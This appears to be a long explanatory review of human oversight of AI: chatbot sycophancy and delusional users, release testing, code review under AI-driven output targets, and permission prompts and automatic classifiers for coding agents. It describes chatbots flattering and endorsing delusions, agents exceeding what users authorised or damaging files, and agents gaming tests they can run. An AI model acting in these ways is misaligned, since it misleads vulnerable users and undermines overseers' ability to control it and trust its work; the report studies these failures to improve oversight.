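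Starting a new chat does more than a break prompt, because after a break the user may return to the same conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a chat grows longer, and a new chat removes the earlier messages from the model's context. Saved memories could bring back some of their content, so teams using this measure should check what their memory feature carries over.

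OpenAI responded that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards, directed more distressed users to professional help and encouraged breaks.

### Finding a few users among millions

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. El Financiero's *El lado oscuro de los chatbots de IA* (2026) converts the percentages into people, based on 800 million weekly users:

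| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The figures are OpenAI's own, and the groups may overlap. The figures count people who show these signs while using ChatGPT, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed, and many of them would have been unwell without it.

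Such low rates make detection difficult. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Each week it would flag about 504,000 people correctly and 8 million incorrectly, so only 6% of its flags would be right. No company could have staff read 8.5 million people's conversations a week, and few users would want it to. Moore and colleagues also recommend such classifiers, and Stanford HAI notes their concern that privacy could be an obstacle.

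Because the signal is usually wrong, the automatic response should do little harm to a wrongly flagged user, such as switching to a more cautious model or suggesting a new chat. Human review makes sense only for the few conversations where several signals agree over many days. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested one way to adjust the sensitivity, by having a language model judge each conversation five times and varying how many judgements must agree. But it used only 30 conversations, all synthetic, which is far too few to tell whether a filter wrongly flags 1% of ordinary users or 5%.

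### Testing for sycophancy before release

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which interested users could try a model early and comment on it. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

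A good sycophancy test has to include users who are right. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers the Reddit forum's members had blamed, and the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. That figure is worrying, but a model that answered at random would score about the same. A model that blamed everybody would get a perfect score, so the test can't distinguish a model with good judgement from a harsh one.

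The measures for over-reliance and under-reliance work here too. Suppose a team writes 100 prompts in which the user states something true and 100 in which the user states something false, then trains the model to be less agreeable:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False claims endorsed | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| True claims endorsed | 95 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Total mistakes | 45 | 45 |
| Ability to tell true from false (d′) | 1.90 | 1.52 |

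The model became more contrary and slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, but a team that counted only false claims would report that it had halved sycophancy. The team should also ask each question without any opinion from the user. If the model gets the neutral version wrong too, it lacks the knowledge, and training it to disagree more won't help.

A test for emotional reliance can follow the same plan. Some prompts would come from a user who cancels dinner with friends to keep chatting, and a good reply would support the friendship. Others would come from a user who only says thanks after a pleasant chat, and a reply that sends this user to a therapist would also fail the test.

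Short tests can't reproduce what happened to Brooks. McGill University describes an earlier study in which researchers presented delusions to eight models in 16 scenarios, half of them subtle, each lasting 12 turns. A newer study by Luke Nicholls and colleagues varied how much conversation came before the test. According to Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, they created a simulated user, "Lee", who began curious about eccentric ideas and gradually came to believe that the world was a computer simulation. They sent the same kinds of worrying message to five models at the start of a chat, partway through and after a long history.

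GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast were all rated high-risk. When Lee wrote that their reflection had done something wrong, GPT-4o supported the idea. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better, and 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes them as hitting "the emotional brakes".

The gap between OpenAI's two models shows that a company can reduce the problem, but it doesn't show whether new release tests were the reason. The study has not yet passed peer review, it used one character with one central delusion, and all four companies have since released newer models. A team repeating it should add users with unusual but true stories, such as someone who really has a stalker, because otherwise a model that treated every user's story as doubtful would score well.

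Independent tests like this are valuable because most published results come from the companies themselves. OpenAI describes its safety tests for big launches in system cards, but each company chooses its own questions and scoring, so readers can't reliably compare scores between companies. Adler, quoted in an article from Santa Clara University, warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI also presented its changes as a success in the post that gave its October figures.

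### Acting on a tester's unease

OpenAI's promise to block launches over qualitative concerns most directly addresses what went wrong in April 2025, but it is also the hardest to keep. If any tester can stop a launch because the model feels off, managers under pressure will learn to overrule testers, but requiring proof would leave testers with no more power than they had before.

A workable compromise is to pause the release automatically for a short time while the team measures what worried the tester. A tester who finds a model too eager to please could trigger a two-day comparison, in which people see the old and new models' answers to the same 200 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the more flattering answer in each pair. If the models are equally flattering, people should pick the new model's answer about 100 times. If they pick it 130 times, chance is a very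 unlikely explanation, and the team can weigh that result against the A/B test. The prompts need to include requests for personal advice, which OpenAI admits it had not treated as a primary focus.

Someone outside the product team should decide what happens next, and the team should agree in advance what result would stop the launch. After months of work and an A/B test showing that users like the update, almost any result can look acceptable to the team.

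### Warmth without false agreement

Many users want a warm chatbot, and a team that tests only for sycophancy may give them a cold one. The people who protested GPT-4o's retirement valued its manner despite its record. OpenAI's first account had already acknowledged that one default personality can't suit everyone, and promised to offer several. Deferring to an AI isn't always harmful. Sharma and colleagues point out that adults sometimes willingly let an AI decide for them, and that this harms them only if it distorts their beliefs or leads them to act against their values.

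Warmth and agreement can be at least partly separated. In the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the response sounded like a close friend or a machine. The friendly style affected how people saw the AI, but not how right they thought they were. That changed with whether the AI took their side. A chatbot can therefore be kind without being sycophantic, for example by writing "That sounds like a painful argument, and I can see why you're upset. Your sister may have felt left out, though."

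Letting users choose a chatbot's personality has limits as a safeguard, because the person most at risk may be the one who most wants a chatbot that always agrees. Brooks probably wouldn't have chosen a sceptical one while he believed he was making a discovery. A team can let users choose the tone, length and humour of answers while holding every personality to the same standard on false claims. It should run the sycophancy and long-conversation tests on each personality separately. Training a model to sound warmer may also make it more agreeable, and an average over four personalities could hide one that fails.

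## Code review at a company that asked for twice the output

Engineers who build chatbots and other software also depend on AI, which now writes much of their code. At most companies, a colleague reads each change before it joins the shared code, and approves it, questions it or sends it back. Teams count on this code review to catch the AI's mistakes. But AI can produce code much faster than people can read it, so reviewers may have to choose between falling behind and looking less closely.

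*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double their output using AI, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging adds it to the shared code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

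### Twice the changes, half the time

The company approached its target after ten months. By then the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI probably caused only part of the increase. The study's main estimate, which allows for company-wide trends, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

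| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

If reviewers have the same hours as before and divide them equally, the time for each change falls to 1 ÷ 2.09, or about 48%, of what it was. A reviewer with ten hours a month could spend 28 minutes on each of 21.2 changes, but less than 14 minutes on each of 44.3. Across the company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by 1.5, which gives the same result (1.5 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 48%). The typical change also became longer, so the time per line would fall to roughly 28% of its earlier level.

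He and colleagues did not record how many minutes people spent reading, so these figures assume fixed hours. The company saved time by letting more changes through without a human reviewer. Because people reviewed 68% of changes instead of 89%, the time for each reviewed change would have fallen only to about 63% of its earlier level. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume three times as large.

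The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers are unlikely to have read twice as many changes just as carefully and found no more to comment on, though someone can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, especially if the change is good.

AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review, so reviewers don't seem to have checked them less carefully than the rest. But by the end about 90% of pull requests were AI-written, which left few others for comparison. The extra time was probably spent waiting in a queue, since a change can sit for two days and then get five minutes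 of attention.

These trends come from one company. Open-source projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. In the open-source sample of *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review, whereas He and colleagues found no difference in rounds.

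### Why a flat revert rate proves little

At the company He and colleagues studied, the merge rate stayed roughly flat and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused a problem. The researchers take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality held.

The revert rate can stay the same while defects increase, because it depends on both how many merged changes are defective and how many of those the team notices and reverts. If 4% of merged changes are defective and the team reverts half of them, the revert rate is 2%. If 6% are defective and the team reverts only a third, the rate is still 2%. When fewer people read the code, they may well notice fewer defects. Some defects also take months to surface, and a team may patch a fault without reverting the change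 that caused it.

Reverts can fall as a share of pull requests even as their number rises. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. Bug fixes grew 2.6 times, but the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether these repaired old faults or new ones. In the week after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than to open a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers couldn't see whether the fix changed the same files.

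A flat merge rate is even weaker evidence, because reviewers who approved everything would also produce one. Over-reliance here is the share of defective changes that reviewers approve. To calculate it, a team needs to know how many defective changes reached its reviewers, which it can't learn from merges or reverts. It therefore has to use changes with known faults, for instance by planting errors.

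### What experienced developers check instead

People who can't read everything look for something quicker to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervised coding agents, which are AI systems that plan a task, edit files and run programs with little direction.

Several developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. They had often drafted the plan with the agent, and it was much shorter than the code. "I just look at the plan," one said. Another developer also relied on plans, but complained that agents make an important technical decision and forget it hours later. In Ghosh and colleagues' writing experiment, asking people about a plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance. Such questions can expose flaws in a plan, but they can't show whether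 the agent followed it.

Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests are small programs that run the code and compare the result with an expected answer. One developer said it is easier to spot a bad test result than to go through the code. Another thought nobody would need to open the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product manager wanted. That second condition is hard to meet because tests cover only the cases someone thought of.

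Reading every line is not always enough. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They read all the code and thought the lines "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the answers matched, but matching answers are weak evidence that they are right if both agents tend to make the same mistake. Reviewers who skip the code may need more time, but someone who doesn't know the language needs help from a colleague who does.

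Some developers sensibly varied their scrutiny. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Another personally approved every line of serious work because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same technology company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable. The interviews show which shortcuts skilled people use, but they don't measure how many mistakes get through as a result. Better agents make these shortcuts safer on average, but they also make developers less likely to be checking when an agent fails.

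### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

A company can also try to strengthen review by requiring approval from someone more senior. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would do this after outages on its shopping site. As *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises the reported rule, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

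Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. In documents obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, puts the number of systems affected at roughly 335. It is unclear whether the approval requirements ever applied, but the plan to add friction for critical systems is better documented.

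In the incident that Amazon does acknowledge, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A rule requiring closer review of AI-written code would have given reviewers no reason to look more closely at this engineer's work. A rule covering all AI-assisted work would depend on engineers reporting every question they had asked an AI. A rule based on which systems a change can affect is easier to enforce. After an earlier incident involving its Kiro coding tool, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use.

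A sign-off rule also requires enough senior engineers. Suppose one of them approves the work of four colleagues who each submit 44 changes a month, about the average at the company in He and colleagues' study. Spending twenty minutes on each of the 176 changes would take almost 59 hours, over a third of a working month. Unless the company frees up that time, its senior engineers will approve changes they have barely read. Experience would not fully protect them, just as it did not protect the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study.

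### A signature without control

A senior engineer in this position may take the blame for a failure they had no real chance of preventing. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, quotes a 2019 definition in which the human "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions".

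*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with about 1,800 participants, on how people assign responsibility. In each, participants considered a two-member bank team that had caused harm, for example by discriminating against loan applicants, but were not told which member was at fault. They rated the responsibility of one human member, whose partner was either another human or an AI.

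Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the partner was an AI. In one experiment the rating rose from 51 to 66 for serious harm, and by nearly as much for a filing error. Participants who imagined themselves as the human also assigned themselves more responsibility. The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as less free to choose its actions. How much of a mind participants attributed to the AI did not explain the effect, so making the AI seem less human probably wouldn't change who gets the blame.

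These results are consistent with Elish's argument, but they come from imagined lending decisions, not code review, and the researchers did not preregister the experiments. It can also be right to hold the human more responsible. A reviewer who had an hour to examine a change, understood it and could have rejected it shares responsibility for approving it.

The argument is therefore a reason to give reviewers real control, not to abolish sign-offs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users bear almost all the responsibility for oversight, while the systems give them almost no means of exercising it. Requiring a signature doesn't give reviewers those means, and it may not make them check more carefully. In the hiring experiment described by Romeo and Conti, stressing participants' personal responsibility had no significant effect.

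A company can check whether its sign-offs give reviewers any control by looking at how often they reject changes. If senior engineers have approved 2,000 changes and rejected none, either the changes were unusually good or the engineers didn't feel able to refuse. After an outage, investigators should find out how many changes the reviewer had to approve that day and what information they had, before asking why the reviewer missed the fault. In its account of the wiki incident, Amazon refers to "user error" but also acknowledges that its systems let the error spread further than they should have. Fixing those systems also protects customers when another engineer makes a mistake.

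### Choosing what people read

Smaller changes are easier to understand, and some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed broke up tasks partly to make review easier. At the company that He and colleagues studied, changes grew larger. But splitting a 600-line change into three still leaves reviewers with 600 lines to read, and a fault in how the parts fit together may not be visible in any one of them. The interview evidence for smaller changes is based on developers' own experience rather than a count of mistakes caught.

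Teams can reduce the amount of code people have to read by choosing what to review based on risk. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. Suppose a team has time to review 20 of every 100 changes carefully, and a careful review catches half of the serious mistakes. If the 20 riskiest changes contain 60% of those mistakes, reviewing them will catch 30% of the total, compared with 10% for 20 changes picked at random.

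That gain depends on ranking the changes well. A team can rank them by how much damage a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it, so a change to the payment system would come before one to a help page. It should also review a random sample of the changes it ranked as low-risk, to check whether the ranking is wrong. The data from He and colleagues show why teams need to ration their attention, but not how many defects this ranking would catch.

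When the people submitting changes write an account of each one, they take back some of the work from the reviewer. An account might read, "This changes how we round refunds. I checked yen and dinars by hand. I have not checked refunds from before 2024." The reviewer then knows where to look. At five minutes per account, someone submitting 44 changes a month would spend under four hours on them, and writing code slightly more slowly may help when review is the bottleneck.

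The account has to come from the human author, because one written by the agent may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. A reviewer can test whether it did by asking the author to explain one unexpected line. Ghosh and colleagues' question about hidden assumptions offers indirect support for such accounts, although they did not test it on code.

### AI as a second reader

AI review is the easiest measure for companies to expand. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found that 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. It did not find that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more code, which may be because teams turn to AI review when they are already overloaded. Reviewers also have to deal with the AI's comments, and 89% checked whether the comments were valid.

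The benefit depends on how carefully people review code once they know an AI has checked it. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 60% of defects and a person catches 50%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%. If the person relaxes and catches only 10%, the total falls to 64%, hardly better than the AI alone. Reviewers could note their own concerns before reading the AI's comments, at least on risky changes, although answering before seeing the AI's answer brought little benefit in several of the medical studies.

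Teams also need to know what the AI reviewer examined, because an approval from an AI that saw only the changed lines gives no evidence about the rest of the program. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a workflow in which agents did the programming and much of the review. The tests and reviewing agents could provide incomplete or misleading evidence, so the human also had to judge what those checks had covered.

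### Tests that the agent can't aim for

Tests are most useful when the agent that writes the code doesn't also decide what counts as passing. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that if a coding agent can run its checker while it works, a passing score doesn't mean it built what the user asked for. Someone other than the agent should therefore choose the important cases and their expected results, and hide some of them from the agent.

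Agents can still do much of the work. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) collects remarks by experienced programmers. One of them, Steinberger, has agents write tests after each feature or fix, although he considers AI generally bad at writing good ones. Ronacher also found agents poor at writing tests but very good at setting up the infrastructure to run them. For example, a person could write the rule "a refund can never exceed the original payment", and the agent could build the program that checks it on thousands of invented orders.

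Independent tests have more direct support than written accounts because *Building to the Test* identifies the failure that independence is meant to prevent. But none of these studies compares the five measures by how many defective changes get through. A team can run its own small comparison on 50 past changes that turned out to be defective and 50 that proved sound. For instance, it can randomly assign reviewers to work with or without a written account, then count the defective changes they approve and the sound ones they reject.

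### Half a million lines in eleven days

In July 2026, a port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, produced 535,496 lines of code in 11 days with one supervising engineer. A port recreates existing software in another programming language or for another environment. The engineer would have had to read about 2,000 lines an hour, day and night, to review every line in that time. Any assurance that the code works must therefore have come mostly from something other than one person reading it.

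Tests are well suited to checking a port because the old program can supply the right answers. A team can give both versions the same input and investigate every difference in output. This comparison can find faults that no one reading the code would notice, and the team can repeat it after each change. A new feature has no earlier version to compare with, so someone has to decide what it should do, and a misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the tests.

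If the two versions agree on all of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, the true rate of disagreement on similar inputs is probably below 3 in 10,000. A program that handles a billion requests a day could still fail on up to 300,000 of them. The calculation also doesn't cover unusual inputs that an attacker might choose. Matching outputs don't show that the new code is secure or fast, or that people will be able to maintain it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues struggled even to change a font size because an agent had written the code.

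Tests can replace most code reading when a trusted earlier version defines the right behaviour, the agent can't alter the tests, and the team can release the new version gradually and switch back if it fails. People should still read the tests and the code that handles passwords, payments or deletion, where a single failure may be impossible to undo. The supervising engineer can reasonably be held responsible for those choices, but not for half a million lines that nobody could have read in the time available.

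## Asking users to approve an AI agent's actions

Many products make an AI agent ask the user for permission before it takes actions such as deleting a folder or emailing a customer, because code review happens only after the agent has finished its work. Coding agents rely heavily on these prompts, and agents that handle email, documents and purchases use them too. The prompts protect users only if users still read them late in a long session.

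### When an agent stops to ask

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a typical arrangement for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, which the operating system usually limits to the current project's folder, and has no network access by default. An approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for permission. The user can approve an action once or, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, approve that type of action for the session. Users of Codex and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also write standing rules, such as one that always allows the agent to run a code formatter.

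The sandbox's limits largely determine how many approval prompts users see. In an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Many such requests are mundane, like running a short script. If too many of them need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises fixing the sandbox's limits first.

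Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from being asked to approve many routine actions. Nearly every request is harmless, so approving without reading rarely causes harm and lets the work continue. The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

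### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because if one request in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5% of requests.

A better measure is how many dangerous requests people catch. In a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced the text of one approval prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since about five in six testers missed the command even early in a session.

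The testers had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. People who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most prompts with automatic review, and did not report how many safe commands the testers rejected.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the agent's work from a user message until it next stops), compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

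Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users who have turned off the approval prompts also have to interrupt the agent if they want to change anything. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing context or a correction (32%) and to deal with an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The data don't show how often an interruption came in time to prevent harm.

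By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off at least some approval prompts, either by using the mode without prompts or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" at the end of a long day may be setting a rule for work they haven't thought about yet. Teams could limit the harm by making these rules expire when the session ends.

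### Why oversight may wear people out

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make their users worse at overseeing them. The user wants the task finished but also has to judge each step as an expert would and foresee its consequences. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and drafts faster than anyone can read them, and spreads them across components that may change or disappear.

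The third part of the argument is that using agents for a long time can weaken people's ability to oversee them. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice people have when they need to take over. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence for skill loss includes self-reports and studies of other AI uses, such as essay writing, so it is less direct than the evidence that people approve prompts without catching dangerous ones.

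The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success and train on them, agents will produce more of both, and users will examine them even less. Thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery in a similar way. The paper presents this loop as a risk and doesn't measure it.

### Showing consequences instead of commands

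Their proposals for developers include displays that restore users' awareness of what the agent is doing. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested one such display in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt showing only the last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

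Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 1.26 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 1.45 |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 1.60 |
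| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 1.77 |

The d′ values, calculated from the two approval rates, rise with each screen. This means the fuller screens helped people tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones and didn't just make them refuse more. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising the same facts around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further eight points, but this could be due to chance (adjusted estimate −7.9 points, 95% interval −19.7 to 3.8).

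Each participant made only 12 decisions, so the experiment hardly tested fatigue, and real users meet far fewer unsafe requests. Reading also takes effort. Rated workload rose from 27.3 with the shortest screen to 43.0 with the last one, and at these speeds 50 prompts would take about 28 minutes instead of 14. The fuller screen therefore suits products that rarely ask for approval. It also needs software that tracks where a file's contents came from. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and the screen can't warn users about violations the monitor misses.

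### Fifty prompts or five

Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to save users' attention for decisions that need judgement. In an invented example, one of 50 prompts is dangerous, and a tired user catches it 40% of the time. Developers then add a filter that lets most actions through and shows the user only five prompts, which include the dangerous one 95% of the time. With so few to read, the user catches it 90% of the time when it appears. The filter therefore raises the overall catch rate from 40% to 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90).

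If the user's attention recovers and they catch 90% of the dangerous prompts they see, even a fairly poor filter would beat the original design, because it would only have to include the dangerous prompt more than 44% of the time (0.40 ÷ 0.90). If the user still catches only 40%, a filter that includes the dangerous prompt 95% of the time brings the total to 38% (0.95 × 0.40), slightly worse than showing all 50 prompts. With that filter, the user has to catch more than 42% (0.40 ÷ 0.95) for the change to help.

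*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that because reviewers tire, the safest policy doesn't ask them about every action. But fewer prompts don't automatically lead to more careful decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading recent bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for.

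| How the system handled permission | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed 8 actions and asked about 10 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Users wrote rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model in the second row sent all seven overreaching actions to people for approval, but people still didn't block a larger share of them. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Perhaps they assumed that the requests they saw had already passed some check, although the experiment didn't test this.

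Making eighteen decisions in about eleven minutes may not tire anyone, so the filter may have had little fatigue to reduce. Some of the overreach was also mild. For example, most people were happy for the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan recruited some later participants only for the third group, so assignment was not fully random. Still, a team shouldn't assume the 90% in the invented example, and has to measure what its own users catch after it adds the filter.

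Real danger is also rarer than one prompt in 50. If one action in 5,000 is dangerous and a filter shows the user a tenth of all actions, including the dangerous one, the user reads 500 prompts to find that one action. A filter has to be much more selective than that to keep people alert.

### Breaks, rotation and the untested proposals

Mitchell and colleagues' second set of proposals is for deployers. They could rotate people between tasks, or between working with and without AI, share long-running tasks across shifts, and train staff to notice when their attention is fading. They could also ensure that the person who approves an action isn't the one who benefits from it, and drop targets for the volume of output, like the one set by the software company that asked engineers for twice as many merged changes.

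The paper argues for a position and reports no experiments. Other research has tested some of its proposals:

| Proposal | Who would act | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Have users decide before they see the agent's recommendation | Developer | On meals and medical cases, with mixed results |
| Ask what assumption an approval depends on | Developer | A similar question about AI writing plans reduced over-reliance |
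| Show history and consequences | Developer | Hossain and colleagues found fewer unsafe approvals |
| Let users set limits in advance | Developer | Yan found that less overreach was blocked |
| Check actions automatically | Developer | Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own systems |
| Rotate staff and enforce breaks | Deployer | No known test on agent approvals |
| Train staff to recognise fatigue | Deployer | No known test on agent approvals |
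| Track whether reviewers seek more information as stakes rise | Either | A new idea, with no known test |

Deployers' measures take staff time, so the lack of tests on them matters. A company could test rotation cheaply by randomly assigning some reviewers to switch tasks every hour and comparing how many known dangerous requests each group rejects. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. Reporting results for groups rather than individuals would reduce that risk.

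### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt it more often, which suggests some adaptation, but this is weak evidence that people learn to spot danger because it doesn't show which mistakes they caught.

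Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations help only people who still have the attention to read them, and that no approval screen can fix an exhausting workload. Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports both views. The best screen more than halved unsafe approvals, but people still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests.

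The most ambitious objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making agents do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this will happen and that safety rules require oversight now. They add that training agents on people's preferences can't replace oversight if the people supplying those preferences are tired.

None of these replies settles whether users should answer ordinary prompts themselves. Mitchell and colleagues propose automatic checks as a supplement to human review, but the developers' own results support a larger role for these checks.

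### Replacing the prompt with an automatic reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode sends riskier actions to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks them. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several paid plans in August 2026 and announced in October that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study (89%). The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so also requiring their approval for every action would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

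The classifier did less well on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. These mistaken blocks cause little trouble, because the agent can usually find another way to continue.

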